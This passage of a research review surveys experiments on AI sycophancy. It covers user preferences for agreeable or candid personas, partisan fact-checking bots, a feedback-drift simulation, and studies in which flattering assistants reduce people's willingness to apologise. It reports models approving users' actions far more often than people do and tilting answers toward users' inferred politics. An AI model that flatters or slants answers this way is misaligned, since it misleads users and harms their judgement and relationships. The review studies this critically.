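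The average level of agreement people prefer can also hide large differences between them. In Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, the neutral assistant fell between the other two in agreeableness and got at most a quarter of the votes. More than half of the participants wanted more agreement than it gave, and at least a fifth wanted more challenge. No single default could suit both groups, which supports OpenAI's case for a menu of personas. These differences also mean that a menu could sort people by how much criticism they are willing to hear, even if the average user is content with the default.

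Some people adjust an assistant to get less reassurance. *I wanted it to feel more personal* (2026), a study of people customising a social AI, quotes a participant who "didn't want it to always be telling me it's okay". Other participants made theirs funnier or wanted it to act as an extension of themselves. A few found a human-like manner annoying and asked for something more like a tool.

### From the experiments to a menu

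Participants in the two main experiments chose by how the replies felt, not from a labelled menu, whereas a ChatGPT user sees the names Friendly and Candid with a short description of each. Naming the options might make candour more popular. Naveed and Fain cite an international survey by Coelho and Hale in which people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value they expected of AI. Someone who would have picked the sycophantic Model B without knowing what it was might be embarrassed to pick a setting called "Agrees with you", but would have no reason to be embarrassed by one called Friendly.

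It is also unclear how much a preference for agreement would draw people towards a persona that changes only the manner of a reply. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2025), 1,000 people discussed a topic, such as whether space exploration is worth the money, with a version of GPT‑5 that argued for or against in an extroverted or introverted manner. People rated the assistant as more trustworthy, competent and satisfying when it shared their opinion. Matching their personality had little or no such benefit, and introverts gave the introverted assistant lower ratings for trust and competence. Each person rated only one assigned assistant, which always took a side. But the results suggest that if Friendly and Candid give the same verdicts in different styles, the people who most want agreement will have little reason to prefer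 either.

Neither experiment asked people to choose a lasting setting. Ibrahim and colleagues' participants chose while looking at three sets of replies, with their problem fresh in mind, and Conlon and Schwardmann's chose for one later conversation. A person who opens ChatGPT's settings is probably not thinking about a specific quarrel, so they might choose more candour than they would when upset.

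The closest test of whether people choose different assistant personalities for different tasks is small and did not measure sycophancy. Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *From Fixed to Flexible*, gave 60 people a chatbot with eight personality sliders, including one for subservience. Participants used it to talk through a stressful deadline, a nightmare about a giant talking sandwich, and a team project with a colleague who wasn't doing their share. They could set all the sliders before starting and then change one at each turn.

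Preferences differed between the tasks, although people generally wanted the chatbot to be engaging, decent and ready to help. Some kept their settings steady, while others changed them in response to what the chatbot had just said. Participants also valued having control. Jayasiriwardene and colleagues used imagined situations, and few people would have much self-image at stake in one of them, a dream about a sandwich.

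The earlier illustrative calculation assumed that 30 per cent of people who change the setting choose agreement where candour would matter. Replacing that figure with the experiment's 54.6 per cent raises the affected share of users from 0.6 to about 1.1 per cent, or 8.7 million out of 800 million. However, 54.6 per cent is probably too high, because the experiment made everyone choose, whereas some people open the menu to escape flattery. The other figures in the calculation are still invented.

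An experiment now in preparation should show more clearly whether people prefer AI answers that agree with them because they want agreement for its own sake or because they believe those answers are correct. Caprini, Goldberg and Jimenez Duran (2026), in *The supply and demand of AI sycophancy*, registered a plan to separate these motives with 800 American adults. Participants will answer multiple-choice questions and rate AI answers that agree or disagree with theirs and are right or wrong. Some will learn the correct answer before they rate the AI's answer, others only afterwards. If people who already know that both they and the AI were wrong still rate its answer higher for agreeing, a belief that it is accurate can't be the reason.

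Caprini and colleagues will also ask how much people would pay for an AI fitted to their own ratings, which neither of the completed experiments measured. LaMontagne reports in *AI Sycophancy* that another team, at the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, is varying flattering language separately from answers that shift towards the user's beliefs. The team hopes to learn which level suits which users, since an anxious new employee may benefit from encouragement that an experienced manager would find a waste of time. Neither team has published results.

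## Experiments and a simulation on politically congenial assistants

Most research on selective exposure concerns politics, and in 2026 several teams tested whether people also choose AI systems for political reasons. Personas such as Friendly and Candid have no political affiliation, so the results apply to them only in part. But politics is easier to study than flattery, because researchers can ask people which side they are on and then see what they choose.

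### Choosing a fact-checker

For *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) built two chatbots that check political headlines. Both ran on GPT‑5.1, but one could search only left-leaning news outlets and the other only right-leaning ones. Each also had instructions to reflect its side's principles. Both had to begin with a verdict of true, false or unverifiable and, where possible, cite a fact-checking organisation such as Snopes.

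In one of the two experiments, 293 American adults picked one of the bots and then used it to check eight headlines. As with a persona setting, that single choice applied to every headline. The menu gave examples of each bot's sources, such as the Guardian, MSNBC and Mother Jones for one and Fox News, Breitbart and Newsmax for the other, but did not call the bots liberal or conservative.

| Participants | Chose the left-leaning bot | Chose the right-leaning bot | Odds of choosing left |
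|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 88.8% | 11.2% | 7.93 |
| Moderates | 75.4% | 24.6% | 3.07 |
| Conservatives | 35.8% | 64.2% | 0.56 |

Liberals look much keener on a congenial bot than conservatives do. But three-quarters of the moderates also chose the left-leaning bot, so it probably had some appeal that had nothing to do with taking sides. Perhaps more people knew its sources or trusted them. If that appeal was the same for everybody, the moderates show how people would choose without any partisan pull, and dividing one group's odds by another's removes it:

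liberals: 7.93 / 3.07 ≈ 2.6, or 72 congenial choices in 100

conservatives: 3.07 / 0.56 ≈ 5.5, or 85 congenial choices in 100

By this estimate, the partisan pull was stronger among conservatives, many of whom followed it despite the left-leaning bot's general appeal. But the estimate assumes that the moderates are in the political middle. If many of them lean left, some of their preference for the left-leaning bot was partisan too, and the estimate understates the pull for liberals and overstates it for conservatives. Comparing liberals directly with conservatives avoids this problem and gives an average of about 79 congenial choices in 100.

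That is well above the laboratory average of 66 for articles. But only about 106 participants were conservative, so the share of them who chose the right-leaning bot could easily be off by nine points in either direction. The menu also had no neutral bot, so anyone who wanted one had to choose a partisan bot instead.

### What the bots did to people's trust

In the other experiment, 412 people used both bots in random order, checking four headlines with each. In both experiments, participants rated how much they trusted each headline on a five-point scale before and after talking to a bot. The table shows the average changes.

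| Headline and verdict | Used both bots | Chose one bot |
|---|---|---|
| True headline, bot says true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| False headline, bot says false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| True headline, bot says false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False headline, bot says true | +0.45 | +0.27 |

Participants mostly followed the bot's verdict, even when its politics opposed theirs. Trust in true headlines rose slightly more when the bot was congenial, but He and colleagues call the difference negligible, and they found none for false headlines. The bot's politics mattered mainly for true headlines that were far from the participant's own politics. Trust in those headlines rose less when participants saw the bot as politically distant.

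People sorted themselves by politics but did not end up with very different beliefs. The main reason is probably that the two bots usually agreed. The left-leaning bot correctly labelled 88 to 91 per cent of true headlines, and the right-leaning bot 80 to 86 per cent. People who chose the right-leaning bot therefore got slightly less accurate verdicts, and the last two rows of the table show that people also followed the bots' mistakes.

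These results may be less reassuring for other kinds of question. A headline is usually true or false, and the required fact-checking sources helped both bots judge it correctly. No such source can settle whether to restrict immigration or whether a message to a friend was cruel. Participants also gave their ratings straight after the conversation, so the experiments can't show whether the changes lasted.

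A bot's name can also affect how people respond to it. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) ran a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans and found that fact-checks by AI systems made people's beliefs more accurate. People's responses depended on their party when they knew a fact-check came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity, an AI search assistant. On the social network X, people who ask Grok for fact-checks are much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse is true of Perplexity.

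The two systems disagree more than the bots in He and colleagues' study did. They gave the same rating to 52.6 per cent of the posts that both had checked, and in 13.6 per cent of cases one rated a claim true and the other rated it false. The answer a person gets can therefore depend a good deal on which system they ask.

### Four ordinary assistants and a payment for accuracy

He and colleagues designed their bots to take sides, whereas most companies say they want their assistants to be even-handed. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) reports the main results of a companion experiment with existing AI systems, led by Michael Heseltine. In that experiment, 1,884 Americans evaluated answers from four systems and later chose one to use when they could earn money for accuracy. The experiment randomly varied whether participants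 saw the systems' brand names or neutral labels, and whether they saw political or general-knowledge material first.

Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. The gap between the parties was 10.3 percentage points in the first task and 19.9 points in the later task, where participants earned money for accuracy.

The payment clearly did not remove the gap. It may not have caused the gap to widen either, because the paid task also came later, when people had seen more of the systems. Paying for accuracy discourages a congenial choice only if people suspect that the congenial system is less accurate. For example, a Republican who believes Grok is the most truthful assistant will still choose it when paid for accuracy.

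Even the larger gap suggests that people sort themselves by politics much less among ordinary assistants than among news sites. If there had been only two systems, a gap of 10.3 points would mean about 55 congenial choices in 100, and a gap of 19.9 points would mean about 60. On the isolation index used for news sites, 60 congenial choices in 100 gives 0.04, compared with the 0.21 that Peterson and colleagues found for American news in 2016. The comparison is rough because there were actually four systems.

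The obvious explanation for the contrast with He and colleagues' result is that ordinary assistants differ less politically. A menu that offers Breitbart or Mother Jones makes the political difference plain before anyone asks a question. General assistants also differ in quality and style, which may matter more to people than a slight political slant.

In the companion experiment, 71 per cent of participants returned to a model they had previously preferred, compared with the 25 per cent expected if they had chosen at random among four. The rate was about 65 per cent with neutral labels and 77 per cent with brand names, calculated from figures that Törnberg and colleagues give for each condition. Habit is one possible reason, but people who liked a system's answers the first time may also have liked them again.

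### Whether people would rather have a neutral assistant

The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall found what looks like the opposite preference in a much larger study. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 Americans made 180,126 evaluations of answers from 24 models on 30 political topics, such as whether the United States should abolish the death penalty. Participants compared answers side by side without knowing which model wrote them, and judged whether each was slanted and in which direction.

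Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models leaned towards Democratic views. Hall's essay *AI's Political Architecture* reports that Democrats and Republicans each rated answers slanted towards their own party higher than the other group did. But Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated answers without a slant much higher. Telling the models to be neutral also made people more satisfied with the answers.

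This is good evidence against the idea that people want an assistant to repeat their party's line. One weakness is that the readers also judged slant themselves, and someone who agrees with an answer may not notice that it leans their way. Republicans saw more left-wing slant in the models than Democrats did, so some answers that Democrats considered neutral may have been mildly congenial to them.

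The questions were also worded neutrally. Someone who asks why the other party is ruining the country may want a different kind of answer from someone who asks for the arguments about the death penalty. In a later large study, *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), people approved of answers to politically charged prompts significantly less often than answers to neutral prompts on the same issues. This suggests that results from neutral questions may not apply to charged ones, though it doesn't show which answers people would have preferred.

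Westwood and colleagues' participants judged Grok the most left-leaning model in late summer 2025, but in the later study it was the only model whose default answers did not lean liberal overall. The model may have changed, or the difference may come from how each study measured slant. Either way, a Republican who picked Grok for its politics in 2025 might have been relying on its reputation rather than its answers.

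The findings conflict less than they seem to, because neither He and colleagues nor Eder and colleagues offered a neutral bot. Participants in the Eder study preferred assistants that shared their opinions, but people may like neutral answers best and still prefer their own side when they have to choose between two sides. The gaps in the companion experiment are also consistent with many people choosing an assistant for other reasons.

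Rating an answer also differs from choosing an assistant. In *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You*, Hall suggests that people may favour neutrality on reflection but, in the moment, prefer an assistant that tells them what they want to hear. This would be a gap between stated and revealed preference, but nobody has tested it by offering the same people a neutral assistant and two partisan ones and tracking which they keep using.

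### A simulation of assistants that learn from their own users

So far, the assistants have stayed the same whatever people chose. But companies train models partly on feedback from users, such as which of two replies they prefer. If each company trained its model on feedback from its own users, and those users leaned one way politically, the models might drift apart and give people more reason to choose an assistant by its politics. Törnberg and colleagues call this loop the "centrifugal alignment spiral" and wrote a simulation to see when it would start.

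The simulation has 5,000 users and four models, each with a political position between −1 (left) and +1 (right). Half the users are clustered around −0.4 and half around +0.4, and their positions never change. The models start near 0, with small random differences. Every round, each user chooses a model, and then each model changes in response to the users who chose it.

Users tend to choose models that are close to them. The simulation gives each model a score for each user:

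score = −α × distance between user and model

The chance that a user picks a model is proportional to e^score. The parameter α is the user's sensitivity to politics. If α is 0, users choose at random, and if it is very high, they almost always choose the nearest model. In some runs, the model a user chose last time also gets a bonus, to represent habit and anything else that keeps users from switching.

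Each user then gives feedback, which is their own position plus some random noise. The model moves towards the average feedback from its users, while another force pulls it back to a shared baseline at 0:

new position = old position + η × (average feedback − old position) − λ × old position

In the main runs, η is 0.05, so a model moves a twentieth of the way toward its audience each round. The pull toward the baseline, λ, is 0.01 and represents whatever a company does to stop feedback from changing a model too much.

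If a model is at −0.10 and its users' feedback averages −0.30, the feedback moves it by 0.05 × (−0.20) = −0.010, the baseline pulls it back by 0.001, and it ends the round at −0.109. If its audience never changed, it would eventually settle at −0.25, or at −0.15 with λ at 0.05 instead of 0.01.

### From a choice gap to a sensitivity

To choose a realistic α, Törnberg and colleagues used the gaps from the companion experiment. Suppose there are only two models and the gap between the parties is 10.3 points. Then 55.15 per cent of people choose the congenial model and 44.85 per cent choose the other. The difference between the two scores is the natural logarithm of the odds:

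ln(55.15 / 44.85) ≈ 0.207

In the simulation, this must equal α times the extra distance to the uncongenial model. If that extra distance is 0.2, then:

α = 0.207 / 0.2 ≈ 1.03

If the assumed distance between the models is only 0.1, α is 2.07. The same gap could arise because people care a little about a large difference or a lot about a small one. For the 19.9-point gap, the two values of α are 2.02 and 4.03. The experiment did not measure how far apart the models seemed to people, so Törnberg and colleagues assumed these distances, and the data fit any α from about 1 to 4.

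The main runs use an α of 4, near the top of this range. A rough calculation from the equations shows that this choice affects whether user feedback pulls the models outwards or back towards the centre. While the models are still close together, the average position of a model's users is about 0.41 × α times the model's distance from the average of the four, where 0.41 is the typical user's distance from the centre. If the four models average 0 and one of them is at −0.05, an α of 4 means that its users average about −0.08. They are further left than the model, so their feedback pulls it outwards. With an α of 2, they average about −0.04, and their feedback pulls it back towards the centre.

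By this approximation, and with the main settings for η and λ, small differences grow only if α is above about 2.9, and only one of the four values from the companion experiment is that high. A tendency to return to the same model can push borderline cases into a spiral, and Törnberg and colleagues report that plausible values fall on both sides of the threshold. The simulation shows that a spiral is possible, but the companion experiment gives little reason to think one is likely at today's level of sorting.

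When the spiral does start, small chance differences between the models' starting positions have lasting effects. In the main runs, the models' starting and final positions had a correlation of 0.974, and a model that began slightly left of the others usually ended up well to the left of them. This can happen without any company planning it. When the researchers shuffled the feedback between models, so that each learned from a random mixture of users, the differences largely disappeared, even though people could still choose whichever model they liked.

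### Training real models on partisan feedback

The simulation assumes that partisan feedback changes how a model responds. To test this, Törnberg and colleagues trained pairs of identical models on feedback from simulated users. One model in each pair had 90 per cent Democrats and 10 per cent Republicans as users, and the other had the reverse.

The questions came from surveys by the Pew Research Center, which record how members of each party answered. For each of 500 training questions, the model wrote eight candidate answers. A simulated Democrat then preferred the answer most popular among real Democrats and rejected the least popular one, and a simulated Republican did the same for Republicans. Training made each copy of the model more likely to give the preferred answers and less likely to give the rejected ones.

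They then asked both copies 160 new questions on which the parties differ widely, without saying anything about the user's politics. On average over five runs, the copies chose different answers this often:

| Model | Questions answered differently |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 40.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 12.1% |

In every run, the copy trained mostly on Democrats' feedback gave answers that were, on average, more popular among Democrats. The effect sometimes spread to subjects outside the training questions. When Törnberg and colleagues removed an area, such as economic policy, from those questions, the two Qwen copies still differed on about 40 per cent of questions in that area. The effect spread less consistently in the other two models.

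Some of the disagreement between copies could be chance, because training the same model twice rarely gives identical results. Törnberg and colleagues did not train pairs on the same feedback in the main experiment, so the consistent political direction is stronger evidence than the percentages. A smaller experiment on pooled feedback gives some idea of how much is chance. In it, they gradually replaced each copy's partisan audience with a sample of the whole population:

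| Share of feedback from the whole population | Questions answered differently |
|---|---|
| 0% | 31.9% |
| 25% | 21.3% |
| 50% | 16.9% |
| 75% | 10.0% |
| 100% | 3.8% |

With fully pooled feedback, the copies had no political reason to differ, so the remaining 3.8 per cent is probably close to what chance alone would produce in that model. The model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, was very small, and the researchers ran each condition only once. But the pattern is clear enough to suggest that a company could prevent most of the drift by mixing feedback from different users before training.

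Törnberg and colleagues call their main experiment a stress test, and several of its features make the effect larger than it would be in practice. The simulated partisans were more uniform than real ones. If 45 per cent of Democrats gave one answer and 40 per cent gave another, every simulated Democrat would prefer the first. Gentler training also reduced the effect, with the Qwen copies differing on only 3.1 per cent of questions and the Mistral copies on 3.8 per cent.

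The simulated audiences were also far more one-sided than those in the companion experiment. With two models and equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, a gap of 19.9 points produces audiences split about 60–40. On the simulation's scale, feedback from a 60–40 audience averages 0.08 from the centre, compared with 0.32 for a 90–10 audience, so the initial push is a quarter as strong.

A menu of openly partisan assistants could come closer to the stress test. If He and colleagues had recruited equal numbers of liberals and conservatives, and no moderates, 71 per cent of the left-leaning bot's users would have been liberal and 85 per cent of the right-leaning bot's users would have been conservative. A company that sold such bots and trained each one on that bot's users would have good reason to worry about drift.

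The companion experiment shows that people's politics affect their choice among existing systems, and the training experiment shows that partisan feedback can change a model. But one step in the loop remains untested, because nobody has yet asked people to choose between the two trained copies. If people can't tell the copies apart, or don't care, the larger differences will not lead to more sorting and the loop will stop. Törnberg and colleagues propose an experiment in which people choose between the copies without knowing which is which.

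### Congenial politics without a choice

A model can also please both parties by giving each a different answer. In an exploratory experiment, Törnberg and colleagues trained models on balanced feedback that stated each user's party. Mistral then gave Democrats and Republicans different answers to about 19 to 24 per cent of new questions, but Qwen did so for only 3 or 4 per cent. Mistral had drifted least under partisan feedback and Qwen most, so adapting to individual users might partly replace drifting apart. This is tentative because each model was trained only once.

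Commercial assistants already seem to favour their users' politics slightly. In the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), 160 Americans asked ChatGPT the same questions about the midterm elections, twice with its memory of earlier conversations on and twice with it off. With memory on, the answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party. Almost none of the answers told people how to vote, and the slant seemed to come from what they emphasised. The results are preliminary, and an effect this small would be hard for a user to notice.

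Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, argue that the usual tests of political bias partly measure how models adjust their answers to the kind of person they infer is testing them. If so, some of the left-wing lean that questionnaires find in these models is sycophancy towards a questioner who seems liberal.

Because an ordinary assistant's answers already lean slightly towards each user's politics, users can get congenial answers without choosing a political assistant, which could make a menu of such assistants less attractive. But people who don't know that an answer has shifted can't allow for it, whereas someone who picks a bot that draws on Breitbart has at least seen the list of sources.

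### What carries over to candid and agreeable personas

He and colleagues' experiment gives some reason to expect that people will use a menu to get congenial answers when the labels make the difference obvious, but the names Friendly and Candid are vaguer than the names of partisan news outlets. The preference for neutral political answers is also not necessarily a preference for candour, because a neutral answer about abortion presents both sides, while a candid answer about a user's own behaviour may be that the user was wrong.

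The finding that people trust facts from an uncongenial bot is mildly encouraging for candid personas. It suggests that users might accept a correction from an assistant they would not have picked. However, the corrections in the experiment concerned headlines about public affairs, and such corrections threaten a person's self-image less than criticism of their own recent behavior.

Participants in the companion experiment repeated their choice at a high rate, even though they had to choose again. Users probably keep a persona even more often, because it stays selected by default.

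The feedback loop is harder to apply to personas on one menu because they share a model. OpenAI's trouble with goblins showed that a reward meant for one preset can affect the others, so feedback from Friendly's users might change every persona a little instead of making Friendly and Candid more different. The personas would also share users. In the simulation, people's political leanings stay fixed, but someone choosing a persona may want candour about a spreadsheet and comfort about a quarrel.

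Pooling feedback also works differently for flattery. Mixing feedback from Democrats and Republicans leaves a model near the middle because they pull in opposite directions, but if most users prefer to be agreed with, mixing their feedback makes a model more agreeable. In the simulation's equation, with the main settings, models that all learn from the same pool of users settle five-sixths of the way from the baseline to the average user. Suppose the scale ran from −1 for very candid to +1 for very agreeable, and the average user's feedback was at +0.3. All four models would settle at +0.25, including any that had started candid. There would then be no sorting, but everyone would have a more flattering assistant.

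A stronger pull to the baseline would limit this only if the baseline were candid. Conlon and Schwardmann's tests suggest it would not be, since all 102 models they examined gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it.

Nobody has tested whether people notice political differences between assistants and act on them, but there is better evidence that they do so with differences in agreement. In Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, people could tell the three assistants apart only by their replies, and more than half chose the sycophantic one. So people notice such differences and act on them, at least when the differences are as large as those the researchers built in. It is unknown whether feedback from users of different personas would create differences that large. Finding out would require records of which persona each piece of feedback came from and how the company used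 it in training, and Törnberg and colleagues note that companies disclose little about either.

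## Experiments that assign people an assistant: what agreement does to them

Who chooses an agreeable assistant matters mainly if the assistant changes its users' opinions or behaviour. Several teams have tested this by randomly assigning people assistants and questioning them afterwards. The effects were clearest when people discussed their own quarrels, and smaller or undetectable on political beliefs. The results depend heavily on what the researchers compared the agreeable assistant with.

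### How often models and people approve

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) first measured how often assistants approve of what users have done. *Science* published a later version of the paper in March 2026. They gave 11 models 3,027 requests for personal advice that people had already answered, in Reddit comments or newspaper-style advice columns, and counted the replies that explicitly approved or disapproved of the user's actions.

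People approved in 39.1 per cent of their replies that took a position. The models approved in 87.4 per cent on average, ranging from 77.2 per cent for a small Mistral model to 94.3 per cent for DeepSeek.

Most coverage of the *Science* paper boiled this down to "49 per cent". Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, for example, told readers that a chatbot is "49 percent more likely than a human" to affirm their point of view. But the figure is a difference in percentage points, as the preprint's numbers for the advice requests show:

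difference = 87.4 − 39.1 = 48.3 percentage points

ratio = 87.4 / 39.1 ≈ 2.2

The models therefore approved more than twice as often as people did. A 49 per cent increase on 39.1 per cent would be only about 58 per cent.

Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* says the 49 per cent figure covers both the advice requests and a second set of questions, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask strangers whether they behaved badly. Cheng and colleagues used only posts whose verdict was that the poster had behaved badly. Human approval was therefore zero by design, so a percentage increase over it cannot be calculated for these posts. On average, the models cleared the poster in 51 per cent of these cases. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* reports rates from 18 per cent for Gemini to 79 per cent for Qwen.

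The Reddit test probably makes the models look somewhat more sycophantic than they are. The set included no innocent posters, so a model could err only by being too lenient, and even random mistakes would count as sycophantic.

The comparison on advice requests also excludes most replies because they took no explicit position. Across all replies, people approved of the user's actions in 12 per cent and disapproved in 19 per cent. GPT‑4o approved a little more often, in 19 per cent, but disapproved in only 2 per cent. The people in this comparison were strangers and professional columnists, who may be blunter than a friend would be. The models are also old by now, since the team tested them between March and August 2025.

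### An ally and an accuser

Cheng and colleagues then ran two experiments on how such approval affects people. In the first, 804 people each read one of four Reddit dilemmas and imagined being the poster. In one dilemma, a man tells his parents at Christmas that his wife is pregnant, three weeks after his brother's wife has had a miscarriage. The brother's wife finds out and cries for the rest of the day. Some participants read a reply from GPT‑4o that cleared the poster of blame, and others read a version rewritten to say the poster was in the wrong.

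In the second experiment, 800 people recalled a conflict of their own, such as upsetting a sibling by not inviting them to a party. They discussed it for eight rounds with a version of GPT‑4o that either defended or condemned what they had done. The table shows how much higher or lower people scored with the defending assistant than with the condemning one, mostly on seven-point scales.

| | Reddit dilemma | Own conflict |
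|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the replies | +0.42 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of using the assistant again | +0.54 | +0.61 |
| Trust in its ability | +0.27 | +0.43 |
| Trust in its integrity | +0.29 | +0.45 |

"Willingness to repair" combines three questions about whether the person should apologise, do something to make things better, and change something about themselves. Estimated from the confidence intervals, the effects in people's own conflicts were roughly d = 0.6 for feeling in the right and d = 0.3 for willingness to repair. Both were much smaller than in the Reddit dilemmas. People know more about their own quarrels than about a stranger's, and have usually had time to make up their minds.

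Participants also wrote a letter to the other person in the conflict. The Decoder reports that 75 per cent of those with the critical assistant apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those with the agreeable one. The assigned assistant therefore made a difference to about one letter in four, close to the one in five assumed in the earlier illustrative calculation. However, a letter written for researchers is easier to write than one the friend will read.

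The biggest problem with these results is that the experiment compared an assistant that agreed with users to one instructed to treat their actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", whatever they were. It therefore can't show whether the agreeing assistant made people stubborn or the critical one made them contrite.

In the Reddit dilemmas, the crowd agreed with the accuser. But for people's own conflicts, the researchers chose situations in which either party could have a valid argument, and nobody established who was right. So some participants who became more willing to apologise may have done nothing wrong.

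An ordinary assistant seems to behave more like the agreeable one. When Cheng and colleagues had standard versions of GPT‑4o and GPT‑5 continue the same conversations, both endorsed users' actions about as often as the agreeable assistant did. However, the experimental assistants had written the earlier replies, which may have influenced how the standard models continued. If the result holds, a user discussing a quarrel might notice little change when switching from Default to Friendly, but much more when switching to a persona that was actually candid.

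In the Reddit dilemmas, whether the replies sounded like a close friend or a machine made no detectable difference to how much people felt they were in the right or how willing they were to make amends. If Friendly and Candid both say that the message about the cancelled dinner was unfair, they should make the user about equally willing to apologise. By the same reasoning, a Professional persona that defends the message could do as much harm as a warm one that does the same.

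The assistants also differed in how often they mentioned the other person's perspective. The agreeable one did so in fewer than one in ten replies. It could be accurate about everything the user had told it without suggesting that the friend might have had a good reason to cancel.

Few people seem to have noticed that the agreeable assistant was one-sided. In their written impressions, 7 per cent of its users and 8 per cent of the critical assistant's users described their assistant as objective or unbiased. The *Science* version includes another experiment, in which the researchers told people that a reply came from either a human or an AI, and being told that it came from an AI did not protect them from the effects of agreement.

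### Comparing agreement with neutrality

Ibrahim and colleagues avoided the accuser problem by comparing a sycophantic assistant with a neutral one. In one study, 391 people discussed a personal situation with one of the two. Those with the sycophantic assistant felt it gave them more validation (d = 0.73), emotional support (0.54) and certainty (0.39), but did not find it detectably more informative (0.07).

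Another study asked 592 people what they expected from talking to someone close to them about the same situation. After using the sycophantic assistant, people expected to need slightly more effort to make that person understand (0.18) and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the matter enough (0.26). Both effects were somewhat larger for friends or relatives than for romantic partners. A user who has just heard that the angry message was justified may feel less need to ask a friend, who might disagree.

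In an additional experiment with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues looked for the kind of harm that Cheng and colleagues had reported. After one conversation about a conflict, people with the sycophantic assistant blamed the other person no more than those with the neutral assistant, and they were no worse at taking that person's perspective.

This null result doesn't contradict the earlier finding, because the two teams asked different questions. Somebody could blame a friend no more than before and still feel less need to apologise. But the null result does suggest that the accusing assistant produced a good part of the effect in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, and that moving from a neutral assistant to an agreeable one would change people less than moving from an accusing one to an agreeable one.

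### Three weeks of personal advice

Most of these experiments measure people minutes after a single conversation. Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week trial that assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, or to no assistant. Those with an assistant had 12 conversations of at least seven turns each, choosing from 16 topics. Every topic involved doing something possibly unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Flattery could do harm on any of these topics, so the trial probably shows larger effects than the same number of ordinary chats would.

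The table compares the sycophantic assistant with the neutral one.

| Outcome | Difference (d) | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for friends and family over the AI as advisers | 0.19 smaller | Yes |
| Satisfaction with real-world social interactions | 0.20 lower | Yes |
| Time spent with other people | 0.03 lower | No |
| Feeling understood by other people | 0.08 lower | No |
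| Intellectual humility | 0.01 higher | No |
| Rating oneself above the average person | 0.06 higher | No |
| Rating oneself above people one knows | 0.11 higher | No (p = 0.08) |

People still preferred to get advice from those close to them, but the preference was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale. The difference appeared early and lasted all three weeks. The scale measures inclination, and the trial doesn't show that people took fewer problems to their friends.

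Average social satisfaction was 5.51 out of 7 with the sycophantic assistant and 5.70 with the neutral one. Ibrahim and colleagues planned this measure as an exploratory outcome, so the result needs replication more than the main results do. If the effect is real, people saw just as much of their friends but enjoyed it slightly less, probably because their friends compared unfavourably with the AI. Those with the neutral assistant felt 0.56 points better understood by people than by the AI, but with the sycophantic assistant the gap was only 0.13 points. This difference statistically accounted for 41 per cent of the fall in satisfaction, though such an analysis can't prove that one caused the other.

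People also felt increasingly understood by the sycophantic assistant as the weeks passed, even though it kept no memory between conversations. They found it more helpful than the neutral one and were more inclined to follow its advice, which tended to be more self-centred. But it did not make them more certain of their views than the neutral assistant did, or affect their general emotional well-being.

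Effects of about 0.2 are small, but Ibrahim and colleagues point out that they can add up across hundreds of millions of users. That is true if the effects last. The trial can't show whether they would grow, level off or fade over a year.

### Political opinions

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments with 3,285 people to test whether agreement makes people's political views more extreme. Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are “better than average”*, describes the first experiment, in which 1,083 Americans talked to GPT‑4o. One group discussed gun control with a chatbot that validated their view, another with one that questioned it, and a third with an unmodified chatbot. A control group talked about cats and dogs.

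*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that the validating chatbot made attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and raised people's certainty by 4.04 points. The questioning chatbot made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme than in the control group. If agreement and disagreement also had opposite effects of similar size in quarrels, the accuser would account for nearly half of the gap that Cheng and colleagues found between the ally and the accuser. This is only a guess, because people may react differently to criticism of their conduct than to criticism of their politics.

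Rathje and colleagues expected the unmodified chatbot to make attitudes more extreme too, but it had no significant effect. This result matters because most people use an assistant that nobody has told to validate them.

The second experiment covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare, using GPT‑5. The third separated validation from facts. Some of its chatbots supported or opposed the participant's view with facts, while others only expressed agreement or disagreement. The chatbots that gave facts affected how extreme people's attitudes were, but Iyer reports no difference between the agreeing and disagreeing chatbots that gave none. Validation mainly affected how much people enjoyed the conversation.

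This suggests that people could enjoy a warm persona without becoming more extreme, as long as it offers the same facts as the others. It is less reassuring about a warm persona that leaves out awkward facts to keep the conversation pleasant.

People saw the validating chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. Cheng and colleagues' participants, who wrote about their quarrels, did not make this distinction, perhaps because people are quicker to suspect bias when the subject is political. People's view of the validating chatbots as unbiased also complicates the finding that people of all parties prefer political answers without a slant, since some may not recognise a slant in their own favour.

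The validating chatbots also made people more likely to rate themselves above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. In Ibrahim and colleagues' trial, three weeks with a sycophantic assistant had no detectable effect of this kind compared with a neutral one. The boost may wear off quickly, or it may depend on what the validating chatbot is compared with.

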